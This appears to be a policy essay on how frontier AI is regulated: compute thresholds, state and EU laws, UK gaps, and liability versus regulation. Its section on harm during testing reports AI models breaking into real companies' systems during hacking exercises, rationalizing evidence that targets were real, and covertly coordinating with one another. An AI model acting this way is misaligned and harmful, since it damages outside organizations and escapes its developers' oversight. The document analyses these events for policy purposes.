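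Summit is the company that legislators had in mind, and every regime covers it. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is about 26 minutes of Summit's revenue, while the EU's maximum is $600 million. A $1 million fine could hardly deter Summit by itself, but the publicity and the prospect of several fines at once might.

Sprout looks like a small business by revenue, but it used 2×10²⁶ operations to train its model. If each chip performs 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, that training cost about $280 million, and investors must have paid for most of it. SB 1047 would have treated Sprout much like Summit, because both spent more than $100 million on training. New York's original act also defined a large developer by its compute rather than its revenue, so the March 2026 amendment moved companies like Sprout into the lighter category.

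In California, Sprout must still report critical incidents and publish a transparency report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists what every frontier developer's report must include, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. These items resemble the nutrition label that a16z proposed. Only large developers must add their assessments of catastrophic risks. California's penalty clause also names only large frontier developers, so the state could not use it to fine Sprout for failing to publish a report.

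The EU has no revenue test, so Sprout has the same systemic-risk duties as Summit, although the code of practice allows small companies simpler ways of complying. Sprout's maximum fine would be €15 million, because that is higher than 3% of its revenue, which is $1.2 million. This is more than a third of Sprout's annual revenue, whereas Summit could be fined at most 3% of its own. The Act requires fines to be proportionate, however, so a regulator would have trouble justifying the maximum for a minor lapse.

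The federal draft would exempt Sprout because its revenue is below $50 million. If the draft also displaced the state laws, as it probably would for most of their duties, Sprout would go from light regulation to none for three years, even though its model would have twice the compute of the draft's threshold for a "frontier" model.

Echo's position depends on how a law counts compute. Suppose its model has 50 billion parameters and learned from ten trillion tokens:

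C = 6 × 5×10¹⁰ × 10¹³ = 3×10²⁴ operations.

Suppose also that 100 billion of those tokens came from a larger model with a trillion parameters. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so generating them took another 2×10²³ operations. Under the AI Act's recitals, the explanatory text before its articles, compute used to generate synthetic training data counts toward the total. That brings the total to 3.2×10²⁴, about a third of the EU threshold and 3% of the American one. It does not include the compute used to train the larger model, from which Echo's model gained much of its ability.

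Echo therefore has no duties under the state frontier laws, despite its $2 billion in revenue. That is a good result if its model is an ordinary customer-service assistant, but not if the model also learned how to help someone attack a power grid. New York's original act would have covered some companies like Echo, because it included models distilled from a frontier model if their compute cost more than $5 million. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final version follows California's definition of a covered model, which has no such clause.

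In the EU, Echo's basic duties are to document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If thousands of European businesses use the model, the Commission could designate it as posing systemic risk. If the product can make realistic images of people, Echo needs safeguards against fake nudes, regardless of how much compute it used.

### The voluntary alternative

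Governments can also ask developers for voluntary commitments. Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which some frontier developers share models with the federal government before release, so officials can check them for cybersecurity and national security risks. In September, leading developers signed the Joint Commitment at the White House, which is also voluntary.

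Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the call promises shared alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate". It sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

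One argument for this approach is that a promise can take effect the day a company signs it. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but its duties begin in January 2027, and developers have released several generations of models in those 18 months. A promise also needs no legal threshold. Echo and its supplier could agree to let a government test the distilled model without anyone settling how to count its compute.

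Voluntary arrangements can also work across borders more easily than laws can. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, depends on cooperation from developers based mostly abroad. Companies may show more to testers who cannot fine them. Engineers can also revise a testing method in a week, while amending a statute may take a year.

A company can stop cooperating when keeping a promise becomes expensive, which is when the public most needs the promise kept. ARI found that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around earlier safety commitments, which suggests that this is a real problem. A developer that delays a release to finish testing also risks losing customers to one that doesn't, so even a sincere company has reason to want a rule that binds its competitors. Amodei published his outline for a binding law two months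 after the White House accord.

California's law combines the two approaches. Each large developer writes its own framework, as companies did voluntarily before, but the state can fine a developer that doesn't follow it. The developer may still weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days, so the law does little to stop a developer from openly dropping a commitment.

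### The United Kingdom

The UK has no statute on frontier AI. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, praises AISI's work but points out that the institute is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that AISI will see a model before release or be told about an incident. If AISI judges a model dangerous and the company disagrees, nobody has to act on AISI's view.

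The committee identified ten gaps. Rules elsewhere already address many of them, at least in part:

| Gap in UK law | Nearest rule in the US states or the EU |
|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk | California defines catastrophic risk but lets developers choose the acceptable level |
| Powers to obtain access to models | The EU's AI Office can demand access |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Illinois requires yearly audits from 2028 |
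| Controls on internal deployment, training and containment | State frameworks must cover internal use, but the states set no containment standard |
| Safety evidence before release | California requires large developers to publish risk assessments when they release a new model |
| Mandatory incident reporting | All four laws require it |
| Powers to restrict or halt deployment | The EU can restrict a model or order its withdrawal |
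| Safeguards for irreversible release | The EU gives open-weight models with systemic risk no exemption, but it cannot recall downloaded copies |
| Liability and redress | The EU's revised product liability rules cover software from December 9, 2026 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | California and Illinois forbid retaliation and require internal channels for anonymous reports |

The rules in the right-hand column are weakest on containment and irreversible release, where a mistake can be permanent. The committee gives particular attention to open-weight models from Chinese developers, which are cheap, easy to adopt and hard to control after release. A British law could place duties on companies that offer such models in the UK, much as the EU does, but it could do little about a developer with no business there.

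The committee thinks more than one approach is needed and suggests that five may be necessary: targeted rules for known risks, a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights with remedies, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. Only the criminal penalties resemble what Howard and Ng mean by regulating harmful uses. The duty to prevent harm would apply before any harm occurred, so a careless developer could breach it even if no one was harmed. The committee wants the government to explain how existing and new laws would fit together.

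UK ministers have been reluctant to legislate, partly because they fear losing access to models. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in the autumn that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Narayan argued that the UK had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacks the energy and data centers to build it and copyright law makes training a frontier model illegal.

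John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Tech Policy Press that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer can lawfully train on its own or licensed material, and one that copies without permission generally risks being sued by the owners rather than prosecuted. Copyright is also a poor substitute for a safety rule, because a model trained entirely on licensed text could be just as dangerous. Since most leading developers train their models abroad, a limit on training in Britain does not affect the models that British companies and public bodies use.

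The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has given more weight to international agreement. He plans to use the UK's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to put AI "centre stage", and then develop a global code. The committee has asked for evidence on how the UK could use the presidency to secure a convention on AI safety and security.

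## How well training compute identifies dangerous models

The compute thresholds in American and European law are based on the assumption that the models most in need of scrutiny used the most compute to train. The research group Epoch AI estimates the training compute of many models and scores their general capability, which allows a rough check of that assumption. On its capability scale, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart, differ by about eight points.

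| Model | Release | Estimated training compute | Capability score | Above the EU's 10²⁵? | Above the states' 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1×10²⁵ | 126 | Yes | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3×10²⁵ | 142 | Yes | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5×10²⁶ | 147 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6×10²⁵ | 150 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2×10²⁴ | 146 | No | No |
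| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8×10²⁴ | 148 | No | No |

GPT-4 was trained with five times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3.2 but scores 20 points lower. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, roughly matches xAI's Grok 4 but used about a ninetieth of the compute. Epoch AI calls its compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, and the scores could be off by several points. But even if the Grok 4 figure is ten times too high, Kimi K2.5 used about a ninth as much compute.

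Training compute used to be a better guide to a model's capabilities. When developers publish too little about a model, Epoch AI sometimes estimates its training compute from its test scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it already knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so scores and compute were clearly related. It doesn't use the method for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first of these, o1, in September 2024, almost a year after the 10²⁶ figure entered US policy.

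### How many models the thresholds cover

In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* forecast the number of notable models above each threshold. "Notable" models include those that are state of the art, highly cited or very expensive to train. Epoch AI first projected the compute used in each year's largest training run by multiplying expected spending on chips, computing speed per dollar and the length of the run. This gave growth of about 4.6 times a year. It then assumed that other models would trail the largest one in much the same pattern as they had since 2010, with a few close behind and many far below, and counted those above each threshold.

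The first model known to have been trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch AI's median forecast is about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its low and high scenarios are about 10 and 80 for 2027, and about 60 and 500 for 2030.

The median for 2027 may prove too high, because most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below 10²⁶. But Epoch AI counts a model and all its retrained versions as one, while a law might count each version separately.

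The EU's lower threshold covers more models. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10²⁵ and another 22 that it thought were below that threshold but could not rule out. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above it by the end of 2028. If the European Commission's evaluation unit kept its present staff of 36, it would then have roughly three to nine models per person.

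Maldonado objects in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that developers would have to pay for audits and risk frameworks for models that pose nothing like a catastrophic risk. That may be true of some models, but developers keep getting more out of the same compute, so a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2030 should be far more capable than one trained with 10²⁶ today. If efficiency triples every year, 10²⁶ operations will achieve in four years what would take about 8×10²⁷ now. Such a model might be well behind the leaders and still be dangerous.

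The threshold is also unlikely to affect very small companies soon. At the chip prices used to estimate Sprout's training cost at $280 million, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million. Epoch AI expects a dollar to buy about 30% more computing each year, so the cost would still be about $50 million in four years.

### Capability without a large training run

Dangerous models that fall below the threshold are the more serious problem. Developers can build highly capable models without a large training run in at least four ways.

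They can find better algorithms. Epoch AI cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 each year. Suppose the factor is three, and a developer trains a model this year with 1.2×10²⁶ operations. A year later, a competitor could train an equally capable model with

1.2×10²⁶ ÷ 3 = 4×10²⁵ operations.

California's law would cover the first model but not the second, although they could do the same damage. After two years, the compute needed to train an equally capable model would be 1.3×10²⁵, and after three it would be 4.4×10²⁴, which is below the EU's threshold as well. It would take a little over four years to fall below the EU threshold at the slowest estimated rate, and about a year and a half at the fastest. At any of these rates, it would fall below the American threshold within the first year.

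Developers can also derive a small model from a large one. Besides distillation, Maldonado mentions quantization, which stores the weights less precisely, and pruning, which removes some of them. OpenAI's small o4-mini scores 146.9 on Epoch AI's scale, compared with 147.3 for the full-size o3. Epoch AI thinks training o3 probably took more than 10²⁵ operations and training o4-mini probably took fewer. Distillation may partly explain why o4-mini scores nearly as high as o3, but the scores don't show how much it contributed.

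How much distillation helps competitors is also disputed. The AI newsletter Interconnects argues that Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, benefited little, if at all, from copying closed American models. If so, a rule against distillation would slow such companies less than its supporters hope.

More reinforcement learning after pre-training can also produce large gains. The Chinese company Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, so every improvement came from post-training. According to the release page, *GLM-5.3* (2026), the new model more than doubles GLM-5.2's scores on tests of exploiting software flaws, and this ability developed faster than the company expected.

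Post-training counts toward the legal total, but it may not be enough to push a model over the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reported in mid-2025 that industry observers put post-training at 10% to 20% of training compute and expected the share to rise. If a developer uses 6×10²⁵ operations for pre-training and post-training makes up 20% of the total, the total is 7.5×10²⁵. The developer could double the model's skill at hacking through post-training and still be below the 10²⁶ threshold.

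Finally, a model can do more computation when it is used, for example by reasoning for longer or making many attempts. A Lyptus Research study, reported by The Decoder, measured models' hacking ability by how long the tasks they could handle would take a human. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks of about 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens and about 10.5 hours with ten million, though its training compute was the same in both cases.

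*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives an illustrative example of a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but might take only 10²⁴ in a model that does more computation when it is used. This extra computation is becoming easier to get. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in the year to November 2026, while the computing power of its chips grew 2.6 times.

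### What counts as training compute

Even where compute is a reasonable guide, someone has to decide which operations to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several questions that a statute would have to settle:

- Should the total include compute used to generate synthetic training data? The EU includes it.
- If a run crashes and restarts from an earlier saved copy, does the repeated work count? A developer whose final run took 9.5×10²⁵ operations, with another 10²⁵ of repeated work, could be on either side of 10²⁶.
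- Does the compute count if the developer tried a new technique that made no noticeable difference?
- If a model keeps learning while customers use it, is all of that use training? Suppose it has 100 billion active parameters and handles ten trillion tokens a day. At two operations per parameter for each token, it would pass 10²⁶ in 50 days just by being popular.
- If a regulated model discovers a cheaper way to train, and the developer uses the method to make a model below the threshold, does the law cover the new model? What about later models that use the same method?

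Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that each of these questions has several defensible answers, so two states could adopt the same compute threshold and still cover different models. New York and Illinois have avoided much of this problem for now by copying California's definition. Regulators who suspected developers of counting compute selectively might also investigate their training records, which would be expensive and do little for safety.

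The answers matter most for models near the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that training Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, took between 5×10²⁵ and 2×10²⁶ operations. Whether California's law applies to a model in that range could depend on how compute for failed runs or synthetic data is counted. The law would cover Grok-3, at an estimated 4.6×10²⁶ operations, under almost any counting method.

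Regulators mostly have to rely on developers to report their training compute accurately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that neither the EU, the UK nor the United States has an independent technical means of checking these reports. Cloud companies keep billing records that would help, but these don't cover developers that own their chips or split the work among several providers. Software can recognize AI training from a data center's power and network use with 95% accuracy, but researchers haven't systematically tested it against attempts to hide training. Meters built into chips might take up to four years to develop and another four to spread widely enough.

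### How close open-weight models are

Companies with smaller budgets are following the leaders closely, as one would expect if capable models need less compute each year. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet Z.ai's open-weight models now trail the best closed models by only months.

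Several groups have measured how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open-weight model's score on a general capability index and finds the first publicly available closed model that reached the same score. The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own hacking tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* separately estimates the delay for hacking.

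| Measurement | Ability | Open-weight model | Time behind the closed frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (best overall) | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo (best American) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a delay of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the gap in hacking has narrowed. Post-training seems to have helped Moonshot keep up. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its own did. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3.

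These figures probably understate how far open-weight models trail closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. The comparisons also leave out unreleased models. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, it is very likely that OpenAI and Anthropic have far better unreleased models than Z.ai and Moonshot do, and that the American companies' months of testing before release give the Chinese companies time to catch up.

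Even so, open-weight models can already do real damage. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes.

Ergo shows how easily such a model can stay below the American threshold. Raschka's catalog gives it 1.1 trillion parameters, of which 55 billion are active for each token. By the usual formula, pre-training would reach 10²⁶ operations only with

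10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 5.5×10¹⁰) ≈ 3×10¹⁴ tokens.

That is 300 trillion tokens. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo 2025) cites one estimate that all the text in the world comes to about that many. Leading models were using around 15 trillion when the paper was written. Amazon may have used far more for Ergo, and may have done a lot of post-training, but the model very probably falls below 10²⁶. Ergo performs about as well as Claude Fable 5, the best closed model available in June 2026.

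A threshold could still be useful if it covered the *first* model with a dangerous ability, because defenders would learn of the ability and have several months to prepare before anyone could download a model that had it. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations looks too high for that purpose, because some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 took less compute. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ is more likely to cover the leading models, though it also covers GPT-4.

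### Four ways to repair the threshold

The simplest fix is to update the compute threshold regularly. The European Commission can amend its threshold without a new statute, and Maldonado notes that California's law requires a yearly reassessment. A few analysts could do these reviews. Ansari cites a proposal to raise the EU threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it periodically.

Which way the threshold should move depends on its aim. To cover only the leaders, it should rise with the largest training runs, by about 4.6 times a year on Epoch AI's trend. To keep covering models with a given dangerous ability, it should fall as efficiency improves, perhaps by a factor of three a year. A threshold starting at 10²⁶ would reach 2.1×10²⁷ after two years in the first case and 1.1×10²⁵ in the second. These differ by a factor of about 190, so no single number can serve both aims. Neither version would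 account for computation at the time of use. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect compute to become a worse proxy even if experts update the threshold, which is one reason they prefer a trigger based on research spending.

Another option is to define the frontier by comparison with the best current model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. By Raschka's measurements, this definition would cover both Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo, however little compute they took to train. Maldonado wants Congress to direct CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and keep it current.

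A relative definition adjusts as models improve, but it stops covering old models that remain dangerous. A developer also can't be sure before training that its model will qualify, because that depends partly on what competitors release. Someone has to keep ranking models, and the choice of test can change which ones are covered. A model might be covered because it is ten months behind the state of the art on public benchmarks, but exempt if private benchmarks put it 14 months behind. The regulator would also have to decide whether unreleased models count toward the state of the art, and if they do, it would need access to them.

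Compute works better as a first filter, with duties that depend on the results of capability tests. Such tests cost little compared with training. AISI gave models up to five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and ten attempts at attacking a simulated company network. On short tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both solved every time, Opus cost about $15 per task, and each of its network attempts cost about $85. At those prices, both tests together would cost about $1,900, or more if the harder tasks used more tokens. By comparison, training a model with 10²⁴ operations costs about $1.4 million at the chip prices assumed above.

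A regulator could therefore set the filter well below the current thresholds. A filter of 10²⁴ would have caught Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10²³ in May 2025, and running AISI's two tests on all of them at those prices would have cost roughly $620,000. Governments can test open-weight models without the developer's cooperation because anyone can download them. CAISI evaluated GLM-5.2 and found it significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

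Most of the expense comes from the experts who design the tests and interpret the results, and from the human volunteers needed to measure how much a model helps novices in a laboratory. AISI says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to bring out their best performance. The regulator would need to repeat the tests after major post-training. Otherwise it would miss jumps like the one from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3. A lower filter would also require small developers to deal with the regulator, though most would have no further obligations once their models passed.

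The remaining option is to regulate the computation used to run models. A cloud company might have to check the identity of customers who run AI on a large scale, or monitor what their agents do. Ansari assessed 20 such measures and found that 15 could build on technology that major providers already sell or use. These measures can address abilities that come from longer reasoning or better tools, which a test of training compute would not detect.

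Setting a threshold for use is harder than setting one for training. The ten million tokens that let GPT-5.3 Codex handle 10.5-hour hacking tasks would cost about $8.50 at the per-token price of AISI's network attempts with Claude Opus 4.6. Many programmers use that much in ordinary work, so a provider would also have to look at what customers are doing, which means reading private conversations and company code or having software read them. Ansari also finds that none of the 20 measures is adequate against a government running its own models, and that anyone who retrains a model can remove its built-in controls. People who run a model on their own computers don't go through a provider. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

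## Whether the law can wait until harm occurs

Developers pay damages only after someone is harmed, but the prospect of paying can make them careful long before then. Some supporters of harm-based rules therefore think the law can leave training and testing unregulated. Their argument holds only if developers expect to pay for most of the harm they might cause, which supporters of capability-based rules doubt.

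### Shavell's comparison of liability and regulation

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out when liability is better than safety regulation and when it is worse. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which appeared in a law journal the next year, named four conditions that matter:

- how much the company and the government each know about the risk
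- whether the company could pay in full for the harm
- whether anyone would sue it
- how much it costs to run the courts or the regulator

A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), gives the example of someone who chops down a tree in his backyard and hits his neighbor's garage. Liability works well in this case because he knows more about the tree than any official could, he can probably pay for a garage, and the neighbor knows whom to sue. It works badly for a dam whose collapse would cost more than its owner has, or for a factory whose fumes may have caused a worker's cancer 20 years later. Governments regulate dams and factories in advance, and Shavell thinks the law's choices between liability and regulation roughly follow this pattern.

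His model assumes that a company chooses how much to spend on precautions, x, so as to minimize

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where p(x) is the chance of an accident, which falls as spending rises, q is the chance that the company has to answer for it in court, h is the harm and y is what the company owns. The last term is the smaller of h and y, because nobody can collect more than the company has. The cost to society is x + p(x) × h. The two are the same only if a suit is certain and the company can pay for everything.

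Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in harm, and a precaution costing $100 million would halve that chance. Expected harm falls from $1 billion to $500 million, so society gains $500 million, five times what the precaution costs. A developer worth $10 billion, with a 50% chance that a court holds it liable, looks at a much smaller number:

0.5% × 50% × $10 billion = $25 million.

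It declines. A developer worth $1 trillion could pay for the whole harm, so it saves

0.5% × 50% × $100 billion = $250 million,

and accepts. Changing the chance of liability gives two more cases:

| Developer's worth | Chance of liability | Saving from the precaution | Takes it for $100 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 50% | $25 million | No |
| $10 billion | 100% | $50 million | No |
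| $1 trillion | 50% | $250 million | Yes |
| $1 trillion | 10% | $50 million | No |

The smaller developer declines even when liability is certain, so better courts would not change its decision. At a 50% chance of liability, only a developer worth at least $40 billion would accept. Safe Superintelligence, valued at $32 billion in 2025, would have declined.

The larger developer has the same problem with a larger disaster. If the possible harm were $10 trillion, halving a 1% chance of it would be worth $50 billion to society but only $2.5 billion to a company worth $1 trillion, so the company would refuse a precaution that cost $3 billion.

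The formula leaves out reasons for care other than damages. Customers may abandon a developer whose model has caused an accident, and most engineers don't want to hurt anyone. These motives narrow the gap by an amount that is hard to measure, but competition to release models pushes developers to take less care.

Regulation is also imperfect in Shavell's model, because the regulator can't tell how dangerous each company is. In his numerical example, potential harm ranges from $10,000 to $100,000 across companies, and the regulator has to set one standard for all of them. The best standard requires each company to spend about $86 on precautions, which is too much for the safest companies and too little for the most dangerous. Liability alone does better than this standard if each company has $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, but worse if each has $60,000 and a 50% chance.

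A legislature can also combine a standard with liability. In the first case, the best policy combines liability with a lower standard of $70, because the fear of suits leads most companies to spend more than that. In the second case, liability adds nothing, because the fear of suits is too weak to make any company spend more than the $86 standard requires.

### How frontier developers fit the conditions

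Developers know far more about their models than governments do, which favors liability. Law professor Gabriel Weil emphasizes this advantage in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), arguing that any safety rule depends on an estimate of the risk, and that regulators have to make theirs before anything has gone wrong. A jury hears the case after a particular system has failed in a particular way, so it has more evidence.

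But even a developer that knows more than the government can know too little about the dangers of its models. In an extension of his model, Shavell shows that the case for regulation is stronger when companies underestimate a danger that the regulator understands. No regulator generally understands the dangers of AI better than the leading companies do, but one that examined all their models might notice that two companies' models shared a flaw.

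Courts have limited knowledge too. Dean Ball, who with Ramakrishnan proposed regulating large developers as companies, is skeptical of liability for AI development. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he points out that judges and juries with no particular expertise would write the first standards, in the order that accidents brought them cases. Since most suits end in dismissal or settlement, courts would also write few standards.

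A developer's ability to pay depends on the kind of harm. A large developer could easily compensate a company whose servers its model had damaged, but no developer could pay for a pandemic. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, concedes that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible. A company's market value also overstates what victims could collect, because much of it reflects expected future profits, which a disaster might wipe out.

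The chance of a suit varies even more. Victims may not sue if the harm is hard to trace, appears years later or is spread thinly among many people, and AI can cause all three kinds of harm. If a scammer uses a modified open-weight model to take $300 each from 50,000 people, the total is $15 million, but no victim knows which model wrote the messages, and none has lost enough to justify hiring a lawyer. A developer's part in a harm can also be too indirect for any court to plausibly hold it liable, as in Weil's hypothetical case where Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it, and OpenAI hurries to stay ahead and releases something harmful.

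Ball has the opposite worry, that people will sue whoever has the most money. His example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic and sold mainly to Westerners. If a business used Manus in a way that injured someone, Anthropic would be by far the easiest target, however small its share of the blame. The risk of being sued can therefore be too low for one developer and too high for another.

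Under liability, nobody pays for a trial until something goes wrong, whereas a regulator needs staff every year. But trials are expensive. According to Ball, victims receive roughly half of the money paid out in US injury suits, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal scheme that compensates people injured by vaccines. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, concludes from such figures that compensation alone can't justify the liability system, since ordinary insurance compensates people more cheaply. The system is justified mainly by the incentive it creates to be careful, and that incentive is weak when developers could not pay the damages.

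A regulator for frontier developers would also be cheap, because there are so few developers to oversee. Employing 200 people at $250,000 each would cost $50 million a year, half the price of the precaution in the example above. This excludes the developers' compliance costs, which may be much higher.

### Harm during testing

Harm can come from a model that its developer is testing, as well as from one that people are using. In 2026, four developers disclosed that models they were testing had entered other companies' systems.

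OpenAI was the first to disclose such a case, the break-in at Hugging Face. The models took about 17,000 separate actions in under two days, according to *AI Gone Rogue*, an alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's researchers later found that the models had been exchanging messages on an internal board and helping one another without the company's knowledge.

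The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reported that Claude models had broken into three organizations' systems. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

In all four of its cases, Anthropic had given Claude an exercise to break into a fictional target and told it that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. One model published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Another attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. A third, an internal research model, stopped after identifying the systems as real,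 but it continued in most reruns started from earlier points in the exercise.

Meta disclosed a similar case on August 5. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes it to a configuration error as well, whereas OpenAI's models had escaped through a previously unknown software flaw. In May, Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during a test, and Google confirmed this months later. According to a news report quoted by Willison (2026), an outside testing firm, Irregular, ran the Google test and was also involved in the incidents at the other three developers.

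These cases show that a model can harm outsiders before its developer releases it, so a rule that takes effect at release would come too late for some harms. They also show how little a developer may know about its own models. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not warned it of misconduct this serious, and in July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September it had concluded that the models were partly at fault, because they explained away evidence that their targets were real and were reckless in trying to finish the task. When Anthropic recreated the worst case in a simulation, the model involved took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

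The incidents are weaker evidence for regulating training. The models did the damage during hacking exercises, not during training, when they had a connection to the internet and their usual safeguards were switched off. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four of its cases. A legislature could require that isolation of anyone who tests a model's hacking skills, however much compute was used to train the model. The damage was also not catastrophic. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes the Hugging Face breach as causing limited financial loss and no physical injury. In Anthropic's cases, the models stuck to their assigned tasks, and the company found no sign that they tried to hide what they had done.

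In a letter to Meta, Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) argued that the country "cannot wait for a more consequential incident" before it sets federal rules on testing, containment and disclosure. The damages from the 2026 cases were well within what any of the four companies could pay, so the senator's argument depends on the possibility that a less careful test of a more capable model could damage a hospital or a power grid.

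### What existing law could do about the test incidents

Supporters of harm-based rules can point out that the law already covered these cases. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to enter computers without permission and lets victims sue for their losses. In June 2026, before any of the disclosures, an executive order directed the attorney general to prioritize enforcing the act against people who use AI to break into computers.

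Lawyers disagree about how well the statute fits, and no court has ruled on the question. Cohen and colleagues point to a provision on recklessly causing damage, and suggest a prosecutor could argue that it is reckless to run a powerful hacking model with its safeguards off and some link to the outside. They cite a 1991 case in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program had spread through university and government computers without further direction from him. But Morris released his program on purpose, while OpenAI was trying to contain its models. The provision also applies only to someone who intentionally enters the computer, so a commentary on Mondaq concludes that an ordinary negligence claim fits better.

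A victim who claims negligence must show that the developer failed to take reasonable precautions against a foreseeable harm. Each incident makes this easier to show, legal experts told the Independent Tribune for *When AI goes rogue*. Before July 2026, OpenAI might have argued that nobody could have expected its models to escape and attack a stranger, but a developer whose models did the same today would have trouble making that argument.

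The law firm Mishcon de Reya says Britain's Computer Misuse Act, which dates from 1990, may not cover someone who negligently or recklessly releases a harmful system. A parliamentary committee has listed liability among the gaps in UK law on AI.

Even Ball, who opposes holding developers liable for what their customers do, would hold them liable here. In 2025 he wrote that few would dispute OpenAI's responsibility if one of its models escaped from a secure test and began defrauding people on the internet. Liability has also begun to affect behavior without a verdict. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record who approved each decision to reduce safeguards, and what containment they relied on, because such a record can be a defense against a charge of recklessness. Having to write down its reasons may make a company think harder about them, but it may only improve the company's records.

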